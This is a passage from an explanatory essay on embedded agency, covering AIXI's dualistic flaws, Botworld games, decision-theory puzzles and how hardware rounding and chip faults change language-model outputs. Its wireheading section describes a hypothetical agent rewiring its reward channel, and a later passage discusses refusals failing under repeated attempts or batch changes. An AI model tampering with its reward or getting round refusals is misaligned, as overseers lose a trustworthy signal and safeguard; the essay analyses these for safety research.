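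Bensinger notes in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* that if an agent can die, the bridge should also cover the physical states in which it would have no data at all, such as a broken box for the robot. The same bridge could cover overheating, a power cut or a planned upgrade, so Bensinger is not satisfied with a patch that only makes the agent avoid anvils. In the discussion of his post *Bridge Collapse* (2014), he writes that the aim is to know "anything and everything useful about the physical conditions for your computations".

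One commenter there replied that the distinction may not be fundamental. They argued that people start out as intuitive dualists and change their minds when they see what drugs and head injuries do, so a capable learner could do the same. Bensinger accepted that a crude fix might be good enough, but doubted that anyone could find a single fix for every case. His own proposal also leaves a lot of work to do, because almost any physics can fit almost any data if the bridge is complicated enough. The agent therefore needs a principled way to trade off the simplicity of the physics against that of the bridge. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, discussed in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), is a later attempt to formalize this kind of reasoning.

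In 2014, Bensinger worried mainly that dualistic designs would never work as general intelligences. He feared they would occupy the researchers who wanted clean, understandable systems while someone else succeeded by messy trial and error. The most capable systems since then have come from deep learning and not from AIXI, though this does not show that dualism held AIXI back.

### Two games that practice does not help with

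Soares describes a game in which an agent never does well even though it can start again after every failure, so irreversible mistakes are not the whole problem.

The Precommitment game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots carry their programs with them. A robot called Rob holds cargo worth $1, and another robot, Omega, holds cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if it can see that Rob is bound to keep the bargain. To check, it reads the first eight registers, or memory slots, of Rob's computer, which must contain a simple program that drops the $1 cargo on the next turn and then waits. The game lasts five steps, and Rob can play it as many times as it likes with its memory intact.

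A short program written for the purpose wins easily, but an AIXItl running on Rob's computer never wins, however large it is and however long it practises. It controls only the register that holds its next action, and Omega wants to see changes in the other registers. To win, it would have to replace itself for a turn with a much simpler program, but AIXItl always runs the same program.

The HeatingUp game is less artificial. Rob and Omega get 2 points each if both cooperate. If Rob exploits Omega's cooperation, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, both get 1. To work out how to exploit Omega, Rob has to do a long calculation that heats its processor, and Omega can measure the heat. If Omega defects whenever Rob heats up, Rob's sensible policy is to cooperate without thinking hard. AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs before every action, so it is always hot, Omega always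 defects, and AIXItl gets 1 point a round instead of 2. It would do better against an Omega that could learn that heat isn't a sign of exploitation in a robot that is always hot.

One could object that the Precommitment game is unfair, since people cannot rearrange their neurons at will either. Soares accepts that an AIXItl outside Botworld could design a winning program for Rob. He claims that the formal guarantees for AIXItl fail once it is inside Botworld, because its own code affects the outcome and it cannot control that code.

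Connecting its output to the code would give it control, but the result would no longer be AIXItl, and AIXItl's guarantees would not apply to it. One commenter suggested that a protected copy of AIXItl could instead write a temporary program for Rob, let it run, and then take over again from a backup. This agent could probably win the game, but the commenter pointed out that it still would not understand that it could die, and that something in the environment could interfere with the backup.

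### Wireheading

Wireheading means raising the reward signal by interfering with the reward mechanism instead of doing what the reward was meant to measure. The name comes from experiments in which animals pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire.

Suppose the robot in the earlier illustration has a reward channel that can carry up to 5 points a step, and that rewiring the channel takes 20 steps, during which the robot earns no points. Over 100 steps, it would earn 100 points by working, or 400 by rewiring the channel and then collecting the maximum for the remaining 80 steps. AIXI maximises the reward that arrives through its input channel, so it would rewire the channel if it found out how. In the discussion of Soares's post, people who disagreed about much else agreed that AIXI would use electromagnetic radiation to flip bits on its own input if this increased its reward.

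Rewiring the reward channel is a different fault from the anvil problem. The robot that dismantles the box makes a false forecast and ends up with less reward than it expected, while the one that rewires its reward channel forecasts correctly and gets its 400 points. Understanding its own hardware better would make this second robot more likely to succeed.

To resist wireheading, an agent seems to need a goal about the world, such as making paperclips, instead of a reward signal. It also seems to need a good bridge hypothesis, an accurate account of how its sensors connect to the world. Bensinger points out that a dualistic agent that edits its camera feed to show billions of paperclips might treat the edit as a way of creating real ones. An agent with a good bridge hypothesis could tell whether there were more paperclips in the world or only in the picture.

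### Demski and Garrabrant's four problems

AIXI also avoids some difficulties because it is separate from the world. Demski and Garrabrant sort an embedded agent's problems into four overlapping groups, and several of these problems appear only when the agent reasons about itself.

The first problem is in decision theory. AIXI can compare actions because it treats them as inputs from outside the world. An embedded agent's choice is itself a fact about the world, and if the agent can predict that fact, it is hard to say what would happen if it chose differently. Suppose an agent wants only money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

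This agent can end up taking the $5. Consider the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If the statement had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. The agent's own logical system can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

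A little uncertainty about its own actions does not reliably fix this problem. If an agent allows for the chance that a cosmic ray will hit its circuits and make it take the other option, it is comparing its normal choice with what happens when it malfunctions. It might then avoid a good option only because it associates that option with being broken. Making the agent try each option occasionally gives it real experience to learn from, but only if it meets similar situations often enough.

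An agent like Emmy also has difficulty with embedded world-models, because she cannot fit her whole world into her model of it. Standard Bayesian learning starts with a list of complete hypotheses and rules out those that fail, and its guarantees usually require the true hypothesis to be on the list. Emmy may also discover that the world does not contain the things her goal refers to, much as physicists gave up the idea of an ether.

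Robust delegation concerns agents that build or become something more capable. The original agent has to make sure that a successor it cannot fully predict will keep the original's goals. The successor has to respect the wishes of a less intelligent agent whose instructions may be confused. People who train an AI system are in the original agent's position, and so is an agent that rewrites its own code.

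Subsystem alignment concerns conflict between the parts of an agent. A program whose goal is to save the world might create a part whose only task is to make money, and that part might produce plans that make money but wreck everything else. Such a conflict could also arise by accident, because a broad enough search for good solutions may turn up one that is itself an agent with goals. AIXI avoids the problem because it is, in effect, indivisible.

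### An agent that the world computes

The most direct repair is to stop treating the agent's calculation as something separate. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, do this in two stages. They first store the agent's code and memory in the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program it actually gets. An outside computer still runs the program. In the second stage, they remove this computer and let the environment do the running too. The value of a history of agent states is then:

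V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × { γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) }

Here πₜ is the agent's complete state at step t, including its code and memory, and ρ is the probability that the world turns the earlier states into that one. The utility function u scores the history so far, and γₜ sets how much step t counts. The formula lacks AIXI's row of "max" terms. The programmers make the only choice at the start, when they pick the best initial program, π₁, up to a maximum length, and physics governs everything after that.

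This gives the right answer for the box. If ρ correctly describes what happens when a processor is taken apart, a program that dismantles the box scores 10 and a program that keeps working scores 100. Orseau and Ring also give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a patch of cells, and it gets 1 point for every step that a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. The best initial program keeps the heart intact for longest, and it may need to sense and dodge gliders.

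The equation provides a way to judge programs but not a way to find a good one. The programmers still have to supply ρ and u, and ρ has to describe the world well enough to include the agent's own hardware. Orseau and Ring note that once the environment contains the agent's code, no single agent can do best everywhere, because some environment could respond to that particular agent's code in a way that makes it do badly. The line between agent and world may blur as soon as the program starts running, making it unclear what "the agent" refers to. Wyeth and Hutter concede that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they think it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

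### Predicting one's own actions

Wyeth and Hutter try a much smaller change to AIXI, which predicts percepts but takes its own actions as given from outside. Their variant, joint AIXI, treats the whole history of actions and percepts as a single sequence and looks for programs that could have generated all of it. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail, but nobody had proved it.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that joint AIXI can fail even in a very simple world, where its action is 0 or 1 and its reward is always the same number. For some infinite sequences of actions, its predictions never settle on this rule. This is because joint AIXI models its actions as well as its rewards, and these sequences are so irregular that no program could produce them. Ordinary AIXI does not model its actions, so it learns the rule.

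They also proved a more encouraging result. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If they are rescaled to add up to exactly 1, the predictor eventually learns any world without randomness, whatever the actions are. Whether this extends to worlds with randomness is an open problem. The practical meaning of the failure is also an open question, because an adversary picks the actions in the proof, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself.

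The underlying difficulty is that joint AIXI, like AIXI, cannot appear in its own list of hypotheses. Researchers at MIRI had already found a way round this with reflective oracles. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, and it answers randomly where a definite answer would lead to a paradox. A version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain agents just like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because there is a program that approximates a reflective oracle more closely the longer it runs. They say the main limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how it would handle improving itself.

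Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine the two ideas. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each describing the agent and its surroundings together. The agent uses a weighted mixture of universes to predict both its own next action and the percept that would follow. If the true universe is in the mixture, these predictions converge on the truth, even when the world keeps changing because other agents in it are learning. That condition is hard to meet, since the true universe contains an agent that uses the mixture. Meulemans and colleagues proved that suitable mixtures exist, both with reflective oracles and with a new construction of their own.

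Agents of this kind can use their own behaviour to predict that of similar agents. Suppose two copies of a program must each choose whether to cooperate, and both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Under classical game theory, each should defect, because neither copy's choice causes the other's. An agent that predicts itself and its copy together expects them to choose alike, so it can have good reason to cooperate. The same approach offers a way to avoid the puzzle of the $5 and $10 bills. Because the agent is uncertain which program it is running, it does not consider what would happen if a known program gave a different output.

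The results assume that the agents are uncomputable and all consult the same oracle to predict one another. Any practical version would probably leave the true universe out of its mixture. Meulemans and colleagues also found that self-prediction can make bad beliefs harder to correct. An agent might treat departing from its habits as evidence in itself that it lives in a terrible universe, so it would never depart from them and never find out that it was wrong. How an agent could safely change its own code or goals remains an open question.

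It is also unclear how far the framework solves the problem of the box. When an ideal agent of this kind evaluates a plan, it ignores its prediction of its own behaviour and assumes that it will take every later action in the plan. It would therefore still count 99 steps of work in a plan to dismantle the box and then work, much as AIXI does. Meulemans and colleagues also describe simpler planners, which look a few steps ahead and then rely on self-prediction. These seem better able to avoid the mistake, since an accurate self-prediction would show no work being done once the box was broken.

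### An agent smaller than its world

AIXI and most of its repaired versions have unlimited computing power, which is their least realistic feature. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts with a finite agent. Its world is a very large computation, such as the Game of Life, that can run any program and in which each part changes only in response to its immediate neighbours. The agent is a program running in a limited region of this world, with some cells for input, some for output and some for its internal state.

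Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent–environment boundary can exist inside such a world. If the input cells completely surround the internal ones, meaning that nothing else affects the internal cells over the relevant period, the standard picture of an agent exchanging observations and actions with an environment is exactly right. This partly vindicates the theorists who use that picture. But the boundary is only a line between cells and doesn't protect the agent. A glider that wrecked the agent's memory would cross it like any other input, and the damage would count mathematically as one more change of internal state.

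They also proved that the agent's capacity is limited by the size of its internal state, so there are always patterns of behaviour that it cannot produce. Making the agent bigger raises the limit without removing it. From this they develop a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

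K is again the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero, because its future is simple to begin with. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but follows from experience. K cannot be computed in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with a learning program's prediction errors. They proved that an agent trying to maximise this practical version does worse if it ever stops learning.

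In an experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues, the agent observed only its own actions and had to keep producing behaviour that it could learn to predict but could not predict yet. A deep network with the usual nonlinear units soon failed, and its actions lost any predictable structure. A deep network without those units kept producing slowly changing waves, and it did better with more layers. The experiment tests continual learning and includes no hardware that the agent could protect or damage. The researchers say the idea that interactivity measures adaptability is speculative, and an agent could score well on interactivity without representing its own processor. Their formalism places the agent in the world, but whether the agent learns this depends on what its designers reward.

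## Does the hardware decide what the software does?

Software does nothing until a machine runs it, and the same program can have different effects on different machines. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, concludes from this that the idea of intelligent software is flawed. If that is right, nobody can say how capable or dangerous a program would be without specifying what runs it. Bennett's argument relies partly on proofs about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, and partly on a claim about physical computers that engineers can check by measurement.

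### One program, two interpreters

Bennett's argument divides a working system into three parts. The software is f₁, the interpreter that turns it into behaviour is f₂, and f₃ is the reality in which the system succeeds or fails, including any body it has. Its success is then:

performance = f₃(f₂(f₁))

Bennett admits that this is an informal analogy and an abuse of notation. In it, software interacts with the world only as interpreted, which is f₂(f₁). Bennett calls a claim about how well f₁ would do by itself "subjective" because f₁'s performance depends on an interpreter that the claim leaves out.

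Suppose two heating controllers run the same program, "if the room is below 20 degrees, output 1; otherwise, output 0". In the first, 1 switches the heater on and 0 switches it off, so a room that starts at 18 degrees warms up to 20 and stays close to that. In the second, an electrician has swapped the wires, so 1 switches the heater off and 0 switches it on. A room that starts at 18 degrees now cools to the outdoor temperature, and a room that starts at 22 keeps getting hotter. The program has no mistake in it, and nobody could tell from reading it which of these things would happen.

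Real chips have the same property. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) describes a word of machine code, the lowest level of software, as a mechanical trigger whose only meaning is what engineers built the hardware to do in response.

Bennett uses the term "computational dualism" for forgetting that what software does depends on the hardware that runs it. He compares this mistake to Descartes' view that an immaterial mind moved the body through the pineal gland, with software in place of the mind and the interpreter in place of the gland. Bennett holds that software is only a configuration of hardware, so the "immortal" computation that Hinton describes has never existed. This disagreement is partly about words, since engineers can copy weights to a new machine even if software is only a state of hardware.

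### Why intelligence scores depend on a reference machine

Bennett's formal evidence comes from Leike and Hutter, who studied a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure is an agent's average reward over every environment that a computer could generate, with more weight on simpler environments:

Υ(π) = Σ(ν) w(ν) × V(π, ν)

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, V(π, ν) is the reward the rule earns in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w(ν) is the weight of that environment. As in AIXI, the weight depends on the length of the shortest program that generates the environment. That length depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the program, so a different reference machine gives different scores.

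The difference can be as large as the scale allows. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one first action brings a reward of 1 forever and the other brings 0 forever. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An agent that happens to start with the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, and an agent that starts with the other scores below 0.001, regardless of how well either would do in other environments. Another reference machine could swap the two actions and reverse the ranking.

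They proved that for any rule a program can follow, including "do nothing", some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They also proved that an AIXI built with one reference machine can score almost the lowest possible when the score uses another. Their construction gives a high weight to worlds where any departure from some arbitrary rule leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then obeys the rule as long as it expects to earn a little reward by doing so, and it never finds out that the penalty isn't real. The reference machine in this proof is fairly similar to an ordinary one. If "a little reward" means a thousandth of the maximum, the machine can run any program written for the ordinary one with only ten extra bits.

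Plain prediction mostly avoids this problem because, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, a predictor's forecasts depend less and less on the reference machine as its data grow. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad starting belief can keep it from taking the actions that would show the belief is wrong. Leike and Hutter note that designers could make the agent explore more, but it would have to try actions that it expects to have extremely bad results. No one has found a natural reference machine that everybody should use. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over all reference machines instead of picking one, and arrives at the same class of predictors as before.

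These proofs support less of Bennett's case than they seem to, because a reference machine sets how plausible AIXI finds each possible world before it has seen anything, and is not a physical chip. Changing the reference machine is more like training a network on different data than like moving a trained network to another computer, which leaves its weights unchanged. AIXI still ranks first if the same reference machine is used to build it and to score it. Leike and Hutter established that every ranking of agents depends on the choice of reference machine, but they did not study how much a given program's behaviour changes between two physical computers.

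### Bennett's alternative

Bennett proposes reordering the functions as f₂(f₃(f₁)). The interpreter (f₂) is then the laws of nature, which run the world (f₃), and the mind (f₁) is part of that world. The formalism starts from the possible states of the world and treats a fact as the set of states in which it is true. A body or computer can express only a finite number of facts, which form its "vocabulary". A task consists of some situations and the correct ways of completing them, and a policy is correct if it allows exactly those completions.

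A learner has to choose between policies that fit its examples equally well. AIXI favours short descriptions, while Bennett prefers the "weakest" policy, the one compatible with the most statements in the body's vocabulary. Suppose a delivery robot has seen examples of correct stops at a junction on Mill Lane. "The light is red and the robot stops" fits all of them, and so does "the light is red, the street is Mill Lane and the robot stops". Bennett would prefer the first statement because it also fits cases on other streets, which makes it weaker, and not because it is shorter. If every task is equally likely, the weakest correct policy has the best chance of working on new cases.

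Bennett defends that condition by arguing that any other would mean the world favors some goals over others. But people do not pick tasks at random from all possible tasks, so a method that is best on average over all of them may not be best for the ones people care about.

Bennett uses this to derive an upper bound on intelligence. A system would reach the bound by combining the best possible vocabulary with the weakest correct policy. No physical system can do so, because every real vocabulary is finite and a very large one makes tasks too hard to compute. Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to do almost anything, will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed.

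Any real machine must be "more limited" than AIXI, which needs infinite computing power, but this doesn't imply that the machine would be "safer". People have finite bodies too, so a system could fall far below Bennett's bound and still be much better at planning than the people in charge of it. The bound also doesn't determine what the system would try to do.

### When the machine is fixed and known

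If the owner of the heating controller knows how the electrician wired it and is sure that nobody will change the wires, the program determines whether the room stays warm. A claim about the program is then as objective as any other. Developers of language models are in roughly this position. They test the weights by running them on real chips, so their results already describe the weights and hardware together, f₂(f₁).

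Bennett's argument still applies to predictions about a program that don't specify a machine, which are common in writing about superintelligence. It also applies if developers test a model on one machine and use it on another, or if the machine may change, through wear or because an agent has access to it. How much this matters depends on how closely the software is tied to the physics of its machine.

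In 1996 Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, produced an extreme case of a circuit design that depended on the physical chip it ran on. He used a chip that software can rewire, and had a computer breed arrangements of 100 of its cells over thousands of generations, keeping those that best distinguished a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one. He gave the circuit no clock, the regular pulse that normally keeps a chip's parts in step. The winning circuit could tell the signals apart, but it performed worse when Thompson disabled certain cells that had no wired path to the output. Those cells apparently influenced their neighbours through some physical side effect. The circuit also did less well on another part of the same chip, and it worked properly only over a range of about 10 degrees Celsius.

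Thompson's design was hardly a program without that particular piece of silicon. Commercial chips have clocks and well-separated voltage levels to prevent this kind of dependence on the individual chip. When a chip is healthy, the hardware still affects the output mostly through rounding.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions and large numbers in a form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, which is about seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000, the numbers it can store are 8 apart, so it has no way to write 100,000,001. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the steps:

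(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the top line, the computer rounds the sum in brackets back to 100,000,000 before it subtracts. It has followed its rules correctly both times. Language models often use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits, so even 256 + 1 comes out as 256.

Each layer of a language model adds up thousands of products. To save time, the chip splits a long sum between many small processors and then combines their partial results. The fastest way to split it depends on the chip and on how much other work there is. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same automatic search for the fastest settings on three types of Nvidia chip. The search produced the same settings on all three for only 3 of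 9 typical calculations. Repeating it on a single chip produced different settings for 1 of the 9. Nvidia's special units for multiplying grids of numbers also round differently from one generation to the next, in ways the company does not document.

Rounding changes the text only when two tokens are almost tied. Setting a model's "temperature" to zero makes it always pick the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt should always get the same answer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows where two such runs diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" got 46.65 per cent and "know" got 46.64. The runs therefore continued with different words, and every later token was predicted from text that already differed.

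### How much the answers change

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, measured the effect of server load. A server handles several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

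The researchers traced these differences to the batch size, which changed the order of the additions. Many engineers had blamed processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but the researchers ruled this out by showing that one chip gave exactly the same result each time it repeated a multiplication. After they rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

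Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights each on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of Nvidia processor, two or four processors at a time, and three batch sizes. The temperature was zero throughout. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, for two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME (30 problems), 16-bit | AIME, 32-bit | MATH500 (500 problems), 16-bit | MATH500, 32-bit |
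|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives a small difference more time to grow. On a test of 30 problems, 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. The same model's score varied by only about 1 point on the longer test, even though more than 90 per cent of its answers there differed somewhere in their wording. When the researchers let the models choose tokens at random and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the variation between set-ups fell below 1 point for every model, and 32-bit arithmetic no longer had a clear advantage.

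Two studies from 2026 found effects of a similar size. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* reports that at temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. Some of that variation may come from hidden features of the online service rather than from rounding. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models pick numbers, compared an Nvidia graphics card with an Apple Mac Mini that used a different 16-bit format. The most popular number was the same on both machines in 3,575 of 3,715 conditions, or 96.2 per cent. But three versions of Google's Gemma 3 produced no valid probabilities on the Mac, and the researchers did not find out why.

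A change of wording matters more if it turns a refusal into compliance. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that changing the batch size altered an automatic scorer's verdict on 0.51 per cent of safety questions, against 0.14 per cent of questions about ability. When the researchers read 63 of the apparent changes, they found that only 17 were genuine. Many of the others were refusals in slightly different words, so real reversals are less common than the raw figure suggests.

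An apparent hardware effect can also have a cause unrelated to hardware. Cooper and colleagues noticed that one model's standard prompt included the date, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts on different processors. Up to 37.6 per cent of the outputs diverged for that reason alone.

On healthy machines, then, the weights and the prompt determine nearly all of the output, and the hardware changes the result in some cases where the options are almost tied. This is a much smaller effect than in the heating controller, where changing the interpreter reversed the result.

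Small differences can cause more harm during training, because the model learns from its own output. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's answers while another adjusts the weights based on how good the answers were. The two programs can give slightly different probabilities to the same token even when they use the same weights. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics problems without allowing for this mismatch, and its reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the researchers either applied a standard correction or made the two programs' arithmetic identical to the last bit.

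### When the chip gives a wrong result

A faulty chip can produce a number that no order of addition would give. When this happens without an error message, engineers call it silent data corruption. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, whose largest version used about 16,000 processors. Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both figures and reports the first detailed study of how these faults affect a language model.

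The researchers borrowed 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests, and paired each with a healthy machine doing the same training. They fixed the order of every operation, so any difference between the two had to come from a fault. In the test of individual calculations, three of the withdrawn machines made no errors. The worst got almost 3 per cent of the numbers wrong in one kind of calculation. Even so, the errors in the weight adjustments never exceeded about 5 per cent of the adjustments' size.

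When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch on faulty machines, the models ended up with different weights from those trained on healthy machines, but almost the same training error. They also further trained a finished model, Mistral 7B, on sets of exam-style questions. On one set, the healthy machine's model reached 90.8 per cent accuracy and most of the others came close, but one faulty machine produced a model that got every question wrong. Its training error had risen sharply near the end of training, too late for it to recover. On two other sets, the same machine's models did about as well as the healthy machine's.

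When bits flip during training, the immediate disruption is a poor guide to the lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits in the intermediate results of small models during training. They found that the most persistent harm came from errors in the calculations that determine which earlier tokens the model pays attention to. These errors had little visible effect at the time but left the model worse at the end of training. Errors in most other places caused a large initial disruption that later training repaired.

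The effect of a single flipped bit depends on its position. In bfloat16, eight of the 16 bits hold the exponent, which sets the scale of the number. Flipping the lowest exponent bit from 0 to 1 doubles the number, while flipping the highest from 0 to 1 multiplies it by about 3 × 10³⁸, so a weight of 0.01 would become about 3 × 10³⁶. Flipping the last bit of the same weight would change it by less than 1 per cent. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that one badly placed flip in a graphics card's memory could cut an image-recognition network's accuracy from about 80 per cent to below 1 per cent.

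A service can also go wrong while every chip works correctly. The compiler fault that affected Claude in August 2025 was one of three overlapping problems. Another sent some requests to servers that engineers had set up for much longer texts. Anthropic says this affected 0.8 per cent of requests to its Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour, after a routine change in how it spread the load across servers. The third was a wrong setting on servers that used Google's chips. This error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

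The compiler fault was especially hard to trace because it appeared or disappeared depending on things that should not have mattered, such as which operations ran just before it and whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. A December 2024 workaround for a related problem had also been hiding this deeper fault, which appeared when the engineers removed the workaround. Ordinary tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

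### The engineers' reply

Engineers can answer that all of this is a familiar kind of noise, which they have ways to handle. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and correct a flipped bit. To catch errors in calculation, Xia and colleagues repeat the most vulnerable steps and check the others for unusual values, which adds 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for suspicious changes to the weights and redo the latest training step when they find one. Both methods worked well, but the largest models tested had little more than a billion weights.

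Rounding differences can also be prevented. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits but calculate in 32, which made nearly all answers agree across their set-ups. Cooper and colleagues went further by fixing the order of every addition in the layers that do most of the computation. Those layers then gave identical bits on three generations of Nvidia processor, though other parts of the model can still differ. The whole system ran between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as the method of Yuan and colleagues. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server generates its answer quickly, checks it against a slower calculation in a fixed order, and goes back if the two disagree. *CoRun* (2026) fills every batch to the same size, so the load no longer affects the result.

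Keeping a model's output consistent still slows it down. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a measurement in which the deterministic mode of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, handled up to 52 per cent less text in the same time. A company with a long queue of customers therefore has a reason to leave such a mode off and accept small differences in output.

Calling some of these faults "noise" is also misleading, because the word suggests errors that average out. Anthropic's routing tended to send a person's follow-up requests to the same wrong server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. One of Ma and colleagues' machines made errors throughout training while its training error looked normal. Monitoring misses faults like these unless someone has thought to measure them. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers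 use, and it has moved some steps to more precise arithmetic.

These studies provide fairly strong evidence of reliability problems, but much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. A test score from one set-up is only an estimate of how the model will behave on another, and faults can damage a model without anyone noticing for days or weeks. The faults in these studies produced odd words, lower scores and broken models, but none gave a model a new goal or made it more capable. This is to be expected, because random damage is far more likely to spoil a complicated plan than to improve it.

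Safeguards are calculations too, and a fault could weaken one without affecting the model's other abilities. If a refusal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each independent attempt, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through. But repeated attempts already have much the same chance of success because tokens are ordinarily chosen at random, so rounding adds little to the danger.

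The engineers' defences depend on having something reliable to compare with. Ma and colleagues could identify wrong results because a healthy machine was doing the same work, and Anthropic's customers complained of problems that its own tests had not found. None of these experiments put an agent in charge of its own chips. Such an agent might have to notice a fault that is affecting its own computation.

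## Are today's deep-learning tools unaffected?

An engineer can accept everything theorists have proved about AIXI, and every difference researchers have measured between chips, and still see no reason to build AI differently. The engineer can argue that today's networks do not work like AIXI and can learn facts about themselves from data, that most of them run in a fixed loop of input and output, that people maintain the hardware, and that tests or complaints reveal failures, which engineers then fix. The strength of this argument depends mainly on what a system's output can affect, so chatbots, coding agents and robots need to be considered separately.

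### The case for leaving things as they are

AIXI's mistakes come from an equation that assumes the agent will still be choosing at every later step, and from a list of possible worlds that leaves out its own computer. A trained network contains neither that equation nor that list. A language model learns whatever helps it predict its training text, which includes server manuals, accounts of crashed programs and descriptions of language models. When asked, a current chatbot can correctly say that it couldn't go on answering after a fire destroyed all the computers that run it.

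Some people doubt that we can learn much about real agents from theories of ideal ones. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, a post from Demski and Garrabrant's series on embedded agents, argues that taking embeddedness seriously will make theories like AIXI "irrelevant or useless". Even AIXI's failures are not clear-cut, since Wyeth and Hutter proved some results that support the claim that it fails and others that count against it.

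The engineers have a more practical argument, based on the fixed loop. While a chatbot answers, a program feeds tokens into the network, the network returns probabilities, and the weights stay the same. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that the standard picture of an agent and a separate environment is exactly right when only the inputs can affect the agent's internal state. A chatbot on a server that is working properly nearly meets that condition.

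Human care can also make up for what an agent does not know. *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay by Bensinger, discusses Hutter's suggestion that a person watch the agent and control its reward with a button. If the agent starts to lift an anvil above its head, the person lowers the reward a little, and the agent learns to avoid anvils before one falls. But the person has to foresee each danger, because, as Bensinger points out, once the anvil has landed it is "rather late to start dishing out punishments".

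That objection is weaker for deep learning than for AIXI, because developers can copy a network. If a model's computer fails, they can load the stored weights onto another one and add the record of the failure to the next round of training. Later models can then learn from an accident that a single agent with no copies would not have survived.

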